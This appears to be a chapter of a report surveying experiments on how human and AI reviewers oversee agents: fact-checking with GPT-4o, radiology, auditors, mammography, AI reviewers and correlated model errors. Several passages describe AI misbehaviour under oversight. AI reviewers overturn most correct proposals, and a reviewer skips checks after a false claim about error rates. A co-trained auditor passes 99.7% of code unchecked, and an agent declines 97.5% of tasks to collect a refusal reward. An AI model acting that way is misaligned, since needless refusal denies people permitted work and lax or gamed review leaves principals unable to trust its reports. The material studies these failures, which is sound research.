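*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) tested that principle with 192 participants in Munich. A briber could send up to 12 points, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and spend 4 points on a favour worth 16 to the briber. The favour took 24 points from outsiders, who were either other participants or the charity Doctors without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

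In some groups, two officials had to agree. If their private choices differed, they saw each other's answer and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute, and after that the honest option took effect. Schickora also varied whether each official received the full tripled bribe or half of it, to separate the effect of deciding together from the effect of sharing the money.

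| Who decides | Average bribe | Deals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 3.2 | 25% |
| Two officials, each receiving the full amount | 3.6 | 47% |
| Two officials sharing the amount | 4.2 | 42% |

The veto made corruption more common. A purely selfish official would take the bribe and do nothing, so a corrupt deal requires trust. Over ten rounds, both sides earn more if they establish that trust, and Schickora argues that pairs were better at working this out. Their messages suggest that arguments about profit displaced concern for the people who would be harmed. Pairs were more likely than single officials to return the favour when the bribe was large, and slightly less likely when it was small.

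The experiment left out much of what makes a second signature useful. Nobody could report a colleague, no outside investigator could catch the pair, and the instructions never used the word corruption. The officials could also talk before deciding. A rule requiring two people to verify a decision separately, like the one in the EU's AI Act, removes that opportunity, though colleagues may still find other chances to talk.

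Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, found that having two people on the briber's side instead of one made no difference in a single encounter but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

### Who should check facts?

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; updated August 2026) reports the most direct test of how to divide decisions between an AI system and a person. In this online experiment, participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance of winning $20, which rose with their accuracy. In some conditions they also saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. The AI system is the agent here, and the participant is a reviewer who can replace its answer.

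GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time of the experiment in 2024, produced the estimates without internet access. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated its raw scores.

A designer can let the AI system decide some statements and pass the rest to a person, and she can tell that person everything, nothing or something vague about the system's estimate. People may respond to each policy with laziness, distrust or misplaced confidence. There are infinitely many such policies, so testing them all is impossible.

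### One curve instead of a model of behaviour

Agarwal and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring a single function, V(x), which is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the AI system's estimate, x. Without a person, the AI system would choose the more likely answer and be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the estimate. The table gives some points on the curve of V(x).

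| AI estimate that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the estimate is right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

The designer compares the last two columns to decide who should handle a statement. People do better when the estimate is between 33% and 69%, and the AI system does better outside that range.

The shape of the curve determines how much to tell people. Suppose half the statements have an estimate of 24% and half have 81%. If people see the exact estimates, they are right about 76% of the time. If the designer tells them only that about 52% of the statements are true, accuracy falls to roughly 63%. Showing the exact estimate never does worse on average if V is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. The measured curve was close to convex,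 so the best policy is to show the exact estimate for every statement that goes to a person.

The curve could have a different shape in another setting. If a confident estimate made people so careless that their accuracy collapsed, it would be better to show them a less precise estimate so that they kept making an effort. The designer doesn't need to know why people behave as they do, because V already includes the effects of their carelessness, knowledge and biases. To predict the accuracy of a policy, she averages V over the estimates people will see and adds the AI system's accuracy on the statements it decides alone.

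People put in less effort when the AI system was confident. They searched less, and they spent about 40% less time on a statement with an estimate of 100% than on one with an estimate of 50%. This is sensible by itself, as Lijo's model of checking time shows. Participants arguably spent too long on the confident cases, since they were less accurate there than if they had copied the AI system's answer.

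### What five policies achieved

In the second stage, 2,000 other people each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. The predictions below come from the first stage. The times are averages over all statements, including those the AI system decided alone.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without an AI estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
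| People decide everything and see one of three broad estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time. Sending the doubtful statements to people raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, or 16 more right answers per 1,000 statements. Each additional right answer took about 21 minutes of human work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. It would be well worth the time in the running example, where an uncaught error counts as a loss of 600 minutes.

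Showing people the estimate on those doubtful statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. An estimate near 50% gives a person little information. When people had to decide every case, seeing the estimate raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, but the organisation did better still when it let the AI system decide the cases it was confident about. If a law requires a person to make every decision, showing three broad levels of confidence works as well as showing exact percentages.

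People failed to benefit more from the AI system mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that participants' accuracy would have risen by 1.7 points if they had weighed their own evidence properly, but by only 0.1 if they had weighed the AI system's evidence properly. Even a statistical model that combined the participants' answers with the AI estimates as well as possible reached 75.3% accuracy, barely better than dividing the statements between people and the AI system.

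### The independence assumption

The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees. A displayed probability of 50% can mean that the AI system assigned 50% to every statement. It can also mean that the system assigned 100% to the true statements and 0% to the false ones, and the designer grouped them together and disclosed only the average. V gives the same prediction in both cases.

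That is safe if the person's evidence is independent of the AI system's, given the correct answer. But if the two always have the same evidence, the person will be right half the time when it is uninformative and every time when it is conclusive, although she sees 50% in both cases.

The overlap between human and AI knowledge was small in the experiment, with a correlation between their judgements of 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The overlap still caused one visible error in the predictions. People without any AI estimate did 1.6 points better than predicted from V, probably because the statements that were easy for GPT-4o were also a little easier for them. If the overlap had been complete, the prediction would have been 73.5%, much further from the measured 68.9%.

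Agarwal and colleagues argue that their best policy still works despite this problem, because it shows people the exact estimate and never mixes different cases. The assumption is more doubtful where both parties examine the same material, such as a single X-ray. It also applies to a particular kind of decision, since the statements were politically neutral, had an answer on record, and were given to members of the public with no stake in the result.

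### A better fact-checker

Because V describes people and not the AI system, it can be combined with estimates from a newer model. The August 2026 version combines it with estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search, on 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
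| Best division between the two | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Letting people make the final decision on every statement slightly improves accuracy with GPT-4o but lowers it by more than 3 percentage points with the newer model. The best division still sends people about one statement in seven with the newer model, but the average gain per statement sent falls from about 5 percentage points to about 3.

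No person has judged statements alongside GPT-5.6 Sol in this experiment, so the right-hand column depends on the independence assumption. Web search makes that assumption less plausible, because a model that reads the same websites as the reviewer is likely to share more of her mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues also examined 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and judged that the answer key was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If those 20 are typical, the model's true error rate is closer to 5% than to 14%, and human review may help less than predicted.

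### Radiologists and the AI's second opinion

Professionals may use advice differently from online volunteers. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with or without an AI system's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists was treated as the correct answer.

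The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the system was confident and reduced it when the system was uncertain. Clinical history, which the system did not have, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

The harm came from correlation neglect. The radiologists treated the AI system's opinion as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. For most patients, it was therefore best to let either the radiologist or the AI system decide alone.

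The radiologists gave their own evidence too little weight, while the fact-checkers gave theirs too much. In a simple model where the right weight on each source of evidence is 1, the radiologists gave the AI system's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.87. The fact-checkers gave the AI system's evidence 0.8 and their own 1.6. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. Two experiments can't establish this, because they also differed in the task, the AI system and the amount of overlapping evidence.

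### Paying people to think for themselves

In both experiments people gave the AI system too little weight, but a reviewer can also accept its answer because disagreeing takes effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) models a person who either accepts an AI answer or solves the problem herself. Suppose a right answer earns her 6 pence, a wrong one earns nothing, and she would pay 0.6 pence to avoid the effort of solving the problem. If she would be right 80% of the time, she accepts the AI answer whenever it is at least 70% likely to be right. When that likelihood is between 70% and 80%, she knows that she would do better herself, but the extra reward she could expect isn't worth the effort.

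A bonus for right answers that she works out alone can remove this gap. The bonus has to equal the effort divided by her chance of success, which here is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 pence.

To test the idea, the researchers asked 180 people to classify 30 distorted photographs with help from an AI system. One group earned 6 pence per right answer. Another earned 3 pence per right answer, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the problem themselves. The last group also earned 3 pence per right answer, but their bonus for solving the problem themselves was 6 pence and applied only to photographs where the AI system had low confidence.

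The selective bonus reduced excessive reliance on the AI system and improved results. The bonus on every photograph also paid people to reject the AI system's help when they needed it, so they pursued the bonus at the expense of accuracy. This fits the earlier warning about rewarding a reviewer for visible effort. The researchers chose the photographs so that people were better on a third of them, the AI system on another third, and neither on the rest. The selective bonus would improve results less in a job where the AI system is nearly always better.

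### Auditors in Gujarat

Reviewers in laboratory experiments work for a few dollars and face no pressure from the people they check. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied reviewers with a real conflict of interest. The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

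In a two-year trial, the researchers randomly assigned 473 factories to the usual system or a reformed one. In the reformed system, the regulator's side chose auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random share of the measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (tiny particles in smoke), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false reports placed a factory just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come merely from selecting more honest people.

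The factories also cut their emissions, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. This result supports the basic claim of the inspection game, that an agent takes more care when a review can expose him. The trial also supports Tirole's concern about deals between the agent and the reviewer, and shows that a principal can break them at reasonable expense with occasional checks by an outsider.

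The trial changed the choice of auditor, the source of the fee and the repeat measurements together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It therefore offers little guidance to a regulator who can afford only one of these reforms. Two years is also too short to show whether auditors and factories would eventually find new ways to cooperate.

### One radiologist or two

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could decide which scans need both. According to Lund University, which ran the trial, the system gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for them.

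ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier analyses had found the AI-supported arrangement reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%. Those analyses could not show whether it also missed more cancers. To find out, researchers had to wait for data on interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled scan.

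Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They followed almost 106,000 women who were randomly assigned to one of the two arrangements.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers detected at screening, as a share of all known cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
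| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do, but did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89), though Gommers and colleagues report that comparison only descriptively.

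The rise in the catch rate from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. The figures in the table imply about 7.9 known cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.7 in the other group. Random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal, so most of the difference probably consists of cancers that only the AI-supported readers found. Some of these would have surfaced years later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, so finding them would lead only to unnecessary treatment. Longer follow-up could help distinguish the two kinds.

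MASAI strongly supports sorting decisions by risk, since the programme saved nearly half of the reading work without a detectable rise in missed cancers. But it can't show how much of the success came from the sorting and how much from the marks on the scans. The fact-checking experiment separated these two effects and found that the benefit came from the sorting, but a mark that directs a radiologist to a small shadow may be more useful than a percentage beside a sentence.

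### Where the models hold and where they fail

The models do well on the question of which decisions to review. Chow's rule from 1957, which lets the AI system keep the cases it is sure about, beat every arrangement in which people decided everything. The rule needs calibrated confidence, which had to be constructed from a large set of statements with known answers. An office without such a set would first have to check many decisions at random to build one.

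Game-theoretic models predict the direction in which incentives push people, but not how far. Inspectors in Leipzig checked less when penalties rose, and auditors in Gujarat reported truthfully when false reports were no longer profitable. But the exact mixed equilibrium poorly predicts behaviour over a few dozen rounds, so a principal should not rely on it to set a review rate or to dismiss higher penalties as useless.

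The experiments give the least support to the assumption that reviewers have a fixed catch rate. The rate drops when errors are rare, and reviewers spend less time on a case when the agent sounds confident. Both happen as an agent improves, so an organisation that installs a better AI system cannot keep using the catch rate it measured with the old one.

Reviewers' independence fails in different ways, which need different remedies. The radiologists needed evidence that the AI system lacked, such as a clinical history. The officials in Munich already had a veto each, but the chance to talk each other into using those vetoes less undermined them.

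## Experiments with AI agents and AI reviewers

With AI systems, researchers can set the agent's error rate exactly. They can also save a review and work out later what would have happened if the reviewer had had less authority. These experiments can therefore separate a reviewer's judgement from its effort and authority, which usually vary together when the reviewers are people.

### One set of reviews, two rules

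Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, gave AI models tasks with seven options and two duties. The first duty was to satisfy a fixed constraint, and the second was to choose the best option that satisfied it. The reviewer saw the task and a proposed option, then recommended an option and entered the figures behind its recommendation in a form.

Ali applied two rules to each review. Under the broad rule, the reviewer's recommendation always became the final decision. Under the narrow rule, which he calls an evidence gate, the recommendation became final only if the form proved that the proposal broke the constraint and that the replacement satisfied it. A program checked the figures. The reviews were identical under both rules, so any difference in the results came from how much power each rule gave the reviewer.

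A proposal could start out correct, in breach of the constraint, or permitted but not the best. The narrow rule can never spoil a correct proposal or improve one that is permitted but not the best. The direction of both effects is therefore certain in advance, and the experiment measures their size.

In the 96 spatial tasks, the options were policies at different distances from seven imaginary constituents. The best policy had the smallest total weighted distance among those close enough to one protected constituent. In the 96 portfolio tasks, the reviewer looked for the package of public projects with the greatest benefit that stayed within a budget and gave a protected group a minimum level of service. Ali tested each task in all three states with two models small enough to run on a personal computer, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

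The table shows how many percentage points the narrow rule added to the share of final decisions that were the best option.

| Task | Reviewer | Proposal was correct | Proposal broke the constraint | Proposal was permitted but not the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial | Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio | Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio | Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

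With broad authority, each model replaced 85 of the 96 correct spatial proposals with worse ones, a wrongful reversal rate of 89%, compared with 2% in the running example. At an 89% rate, even a reviewer who caught every error would increase the number of wrong decisions unless the agent was wrong more than 47% of the time. The narrow rule prevented all of these reversals and sacrificed very little benefit, because the reviewers seldom found the best policy when a permitted one was in place.

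When given broad authority on the portfolio tasks, Qwen turned 49 of the 96 permitted proposals into the best option and Mistral turned 84. The narrow rule blocked all of these improvements.

Results were quite different in an easier version of the spatial task, where only one option satisfied the constraint. Broad authority led Qwen to spoil 8 of 96 correct proposals and Mistral to spoil 5. The reviewers only had to confirm that the proposal met the constraint, whereas in the harder version they also had to compare it with every other permitted option. A reviewer's wrongful reversal rate on one kind of decision may therefore be a poor guide to its rate on another.

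### Weighting the three states

To choose between the rules, a principal has to know how often each state occurs. If π is the share of proposals in a state and δ is the narrow rule's effect in that state, its overall effect is

Δ = π(correct) × δ(correct) + π(breach) × δ(breach) + π(permitted) × δ(permitted)

Suppose 60% of portfolio proposals are correct, 10% break the constraint and 30% are permitted but not the best. With Qwen as the reviewer, the narrow rule adds 0.6 × 59.4 − 0.1 × 2.1 − 0.3 × 51.0, or about 20 percentage points. With Mistral, the rule loses about 2 points, because Mistral is better at improving permitted proposals that aren't the best and spoils fewer correct ones.

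If no proposals break the constraint, the narrow rule is better on the portfolio tasks when more than 46% of proposals are correct with Qwen, or more than 68% with Mistral. On the spatial tasks, the thresholds are 2% with Qwen and 7% with Mistral.

Ali also let each model write its own spatial proposals, which a separate session of the same model then reviewed. Qwen produced 8 correct proposals, 14 that broke the constraint and 74 that were permitted but not the best. Broad review corrected 2 of its mistakes and spoiled 7 correct proposals, while the narrow rule corrected 1 and spoiled none. Mistral produced only 4 correct proposals. Broad review spoiled all 4 but corrected 6 others, so it did slightly better than the narrow rule, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

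The formula treats all suboptimal decisions as equally bad. If breaking the constraint is much worse than missing the best option, as it may be with a safety limit, the narrow rule becomes more attractive. In the tests with all three states equally common, that rule reduced breaches for both models on both kinds of task, though by only 1 percentage point for Mistral on the spatial tasks.

### Permission to leave a decision alone

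The original form always asked for a recommendation. The reviewer could recommend the existing proposal, but the wording may have encouraged changes. Ali therefore repeated 48 of the spatial tasks with a form that let the reviewer keep the proposal, replace it, or escalate it if the comparison was too uncertain.

Qwen retained all 48 correct proposals, all 48 that were permitted but not the best, and 19 of the 48 that broke the constraint. Mistral replaced every correct proposal with a worse one, and three of its replacements broke the constraint, but it also replaced 30 of the permitted proposals with the best option. Neither model ever escalated.

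The same written instruction to leave good work alone made one reviewer too passive and didn't restrain the other. A principal therefore can't rely on such an instruction without testing it on the model she uses. Limiting the reviewer's power protected the correct proposals however the model responded to the instruction.

Both models are small and compressed, and Ali's paper is a single-author preprint. The tasks also let a program verify the reviewer's evidence, which few offices can do. Ali suggests using evidence gates for matters such as budget limits and authorisations, where a short record can prove a breach. If someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, that person becomes another fallible reviewer.

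### How hard an AI reviewer looks

In Ali's experiment, every reviewer received the complete task. Lijo instead made the reviewer choose how much to check, to test his prediction that checking time rises gradually with the agent's error rate.

An AI system drafted one-page briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. The figures came from quarterly filings published after the models' training data was collected, so the models could not have memorised them. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or the wrong company. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one figure at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and an uncaught error as 600 minutes. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if the draft's chance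 of error was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose, but overall 96% of reviews used either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, three quarters of its reviews used no lookups. At 5%, about half checked every figure, and from 10% upwards all of them did.

The reviewer followed the arithmetic in its instructions but overlooked the value of a partial check. In a separate test, a single lookup caught 32% of planted errors, because the reviewer was good at guessing which figure looked wrong. At a 5% error rate, the average loss with one lookup is therefore 3 + 0.05 × 0.68 × 600 = 23.4 minutes, compared with 27 for a full check and 30 for no check.

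Lijo then misled the reviewer. In 40 drafts, the true error rate was 30%, and the reviewer heard one of three things about it.

| What the reviewer heard | Average lookups | Briefs that kept a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| The error rate is 30% | about 9 | 0% |
| The error rate is 3% | 1.9 | 22.5% |
| The error rate is 3%, but treat such claims as unverified | 2.1 | 17.5% |

The false record saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and led to 135 minutes of harm. Given what the reviewer believed, skipping the check was reasonable, since a 3% chance of losing 600 minutes is an expected loss of only 18 minutes. The warning hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews that included it, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but checked nothing.

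The reviewer missed errors only in figures it never tested. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure. This differs from the visual searches described earlier, in which people looked at a rare target and still missed it. A principal can counter low effort by requiring a minimum number of lookups, which software can count. However, the experiment had almost no planted errors at low error rates, so it can't show whether AI reviewers also become less perceptive when errors are rare.

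Reviewing was wasteful when no errors were planted in the agent's drafts. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smaller model that wrote the drafts, made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. In 20 of them, Sonnet received no information about the error rate, checked every figure and changed nothing. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. By the rule for consecutive clean audits, about 67 clean briefs would have been enough to conclude that the error rate was below 4.5% and stop checking.

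Lijo's paper is also a single-author preprint. It tests one reviewer model on one narrow task, with the stakes written into the instructions. A reviewer that has to estimate the stakes itself may behave differently.

### Training an agent and its auditor together

Both experiments used reviewers that had already been trained. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin, Braverman and Hazan instead trained a code-writing agent and an auditor together to see whether the auditor would stop checking once the agent improved, as happens in the inspection game.

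The agent receives a programming problem and either writes a solution or declines to answer. The auditor reads the solution and either writes a test that should fail if the code has a bug or accepts the code. Both start as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model from 2024. The researchers scored each outcome from the principal's point of view: 1 for correct code that the auditor accepts, 0.5 for wrong code that the auditor catches, 0.1 for a refusal to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm, and −1 for an uncaught error.

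The two models receive rewards that are separate from these scores. A controller chooses among eight sets of rewards, some of which penalize the agent's mistakes more heavily, while others reward the auditor more for flagging suspicious code. It trains the agent and then the auditor with the chosen set, measures the principal's average score on new problems, and uses the result to choose the next set. The main run repeated this 80 times.

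The researchers compared this method with three others that used the same number of training steps. One trained the agent alone, rewarding it only for correct code. The other two trained both models but kept the rewards fixed, one at values of 0 and 1 and the other at the controller's default set.

| Training method | Wrong solutions submitted, as a share of all attempts at a problem |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
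| Agent alone | 62.2% |
| Both, simple fixed rewards | 60.8% |
| Both, default fixed rewards | 59.8% |
| Both, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The researchers call these wrong solutions hallucinations. Changing the rewards reduced them by 52% compared with the best alternative. On LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of programming-contest problems, the hallucination rate was 56.75%, compared with 84% under simple fixed rewards.

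With the default rewards, the auditor did stop checking as the agent improved. A false alarm reduced the auditor's reward by 1 and an invalid test by 2, but there was no penalty for staying silent about wrong code. Midway through training, the auditor was passing 99.7% of solutions without comment. Yet when the controller could switch between eight sets of rewards, it rated this one about as highly as the other seven. This suggests switching mattered more than finding one good set, although one training run per method is too few to be sure.

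An agent can avoid all errors by refusing every task. When the researchers trained the agent alone and gave it a small reward of 0.1 for declining, it declined 97.5% of the validation problems and all 400 problems from LiveCodeBench. The agent trained with changing rewards also declined often, but it still solved some problems and chose fairly well which ones to decline. When the researchers forced it to answer everything, it failed on 86% of the validation problems it would have declined, compared with 58% of all validation problems.

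The trained agent therefore seems to have improved mostly by learning when to decline, as in Chow's rule for character-recognition machines, and little by programming better. On LiveCodeBench, its forced answers failed 85% of the time, about as often as the untrained model's. It also solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems overall than the agent trained with simple fixed rewards, and its system scored lower on the principal's own scale than the untrained models did. Part of the reason may be that wrong code caught by the auditor scores higher on that scale than an honest refusal.

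The auditor was less useful for repairing code. When the agent could revise its solutions after seeing the auditor's tests, the pair trained with changing rewards repaired 10 programs and broke 13, while the pair trained with simple fixed rewards repaired 15 and broke 4. Programming suits this method unusually well because running the code shows whether it works, and there is no such test for work like legal advice.

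### Reviewers that share the agent's mistakes

In this training experiment, the agent and the auditor began as the same model, and in Ali's test with natural proposals, each model reviewed its own work. Both arrangements are convenient, but they make the reviewer more likely to share the agent's mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make the same mistakes, particularly if they share a developer or base architecture. More accurate models also make more similar errors. Song (2026) reports in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that the study covered more than 350 models and that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong answers and the models picked among them at random, they would agree a third of the time.

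Shared errors greatly reduce the value of extra reviewers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Because the judges share errors, ten of them provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number would provide less than five independent judges would. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one AI system seemed significantly better than another only because the calculation ignored the shared errors.

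*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct test of models checking each other's work. It covers 37 openly available models and nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to science questions. The checker was either the model that wrote the answers, another from its family or one from a different family. The researchers measured the benefit of checking as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. This difference is the most a principal could gain by asking for new answers until the checker accepts one.

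Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers. If the checker also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones because it tends to make the same mistakes as the model, the gain falls to 9 points.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from another family check them. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Training models to reason at length made them worse at checking their own answers and those of models in their family, but better at checking answers from other families. A stronger model may therefore be a worse reviewer of its own work, even though it is a better reviewer in general.

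Bias towards familiar reasoning may be only part of the explanation. Lu and colleagues found signs of self-checking in 96% of answers from Qwen3, a strong model family, but in only 1–2% of answers from two older families. A model that has already checked its answer has less to gain from checking it again. The subject also matters. A finished Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as stating it.

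*Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that how easy errors are to detect depends on the capability of the model that made them. It also reports that larger reviewers brought no benefit in some cases, including when they checked the answers of strong models. A principal who upgrades her agent may therefore need a different kind of reviewer rather than a larger one.

Song's own experiment shows how hard it is to separate the benefit of an independent reviewer from the benefit of a better one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the 150 errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But a single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as the two Claude reviews together, and the mixed pair was not clearly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews.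 The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may come largely from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The two models also missed the same errors more often than they would have by chance. If their misses had been independent, the mixed pair would have found about 64% of the errors.

The records behind these numbers are also weak. Song, the sole author, excluded one batch of reviews because most of its text appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The automatic scoring checked the reviews for Korean keywords, but many of Claude's were in English, so it may have scored Claude too low.

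Some errors that AI judges appear to share may be mistakes in the answer key. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge, but it lists disagreement among the human raters who supplied the answer key as a possible cause. Before paying for a more varied set of reviewers, a principal should have someone re-examine a sample of the cases where all the current reviewers disagree with the key.

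None of these studies establishes how much a principal gains in ordinary work by buying her agent and reviewer from different developers. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) covers many real reviews in which one AI system commented on another's code. The kind and number of comments differed between pairs of systems, but the data don't show which comments were right. The study leaves the effect of mixed reviewers on shared blind spots for later research.

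## Evidence from review systems in use

Most organisations that review decisions know how many the reviewer changed, but not how many she should have changed.

### What a reversal rate measures

An appeal court's *reversal rate* is the share of appeals in which it changes the result. Suppose a trial court decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. Appeals are cheap, so 80 of the people who wrongly lost file one, as do 240 of those who rightly lost. If the appeal court never makes a mistake, it reverses 80 of 320 decisions, or 25%. Now suppose appeals become more expensive, and only 60 people from each group appeal. The reversal rate doubles to 50%, although the trial judges are no worse than before and the appeal court corrects fewer of their mistakes. If people appeal mainly when the decision was wrong, as Shavell's theory predicts, a system that works well will have a high reversal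 rate.

The appeal court can also be wrong. If it reverses 70% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones, the 320 cheap appeals lead to 56 correct reversals and 24 wrong ones. The reversal rate is still 25%, but three in ten reversals replace a right decision with a wrong one. The court's records look the same whether or not it makes these errors, because they contain only its own judgment of which decisions were wrong.

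Some decisions prevent anyone from finding out whether they were right. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether he would have returned to court if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, add that calling a release a mistake requires deciding how to weigh the risks of release against the harms of detention. A judge who disagrees with an algorithm's prediction may also have information that the algorithm lacks.

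In baseball, cameras track every pitch, so researchers can compare the reversal rate with the error rate. When the batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it crosses the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it misses. Since the start of the 2026 season, the batter, pitcher or catcher in Major League Baseball has been able to challenge the call, and the camera system then determines the final call. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,447 challenges up to 24 August, of which 53.6% succeeded.

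More than half of the challenged calls were overturned, but umpires' overall error rate is much lower. They were wrong on about 20% of pitches within three inches of the strike zone's edge, and pitches farther away are easier to judge. Players challenged only about 5% of the calls they could have, and they tended to choose calls that looked wrong.

### Tennis officials before and after Hawk-Eye

To find out how review changes an agent's decisions, a researcher needs to know the right answer in every case, including unchallenged ones, both before and after review began. Professional tennis has this data because Hawk-Eye, a system of six to ten cameras, reconstructs where each ball landed with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. It was already recording matches at some tournaments before March 2006, when the professional men's tour first let players use it to challenge calls.

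In tennis, the officials are the agents and Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking system, is the reviewer. Officials call the ball in or out without seeing Hawk-Eye's result. A player who disagrees with a call can have the result shown on a stadium screen, and it overrides the call. Players get two or three challenges per set and lose one only if the official was right, so they rarely run out.

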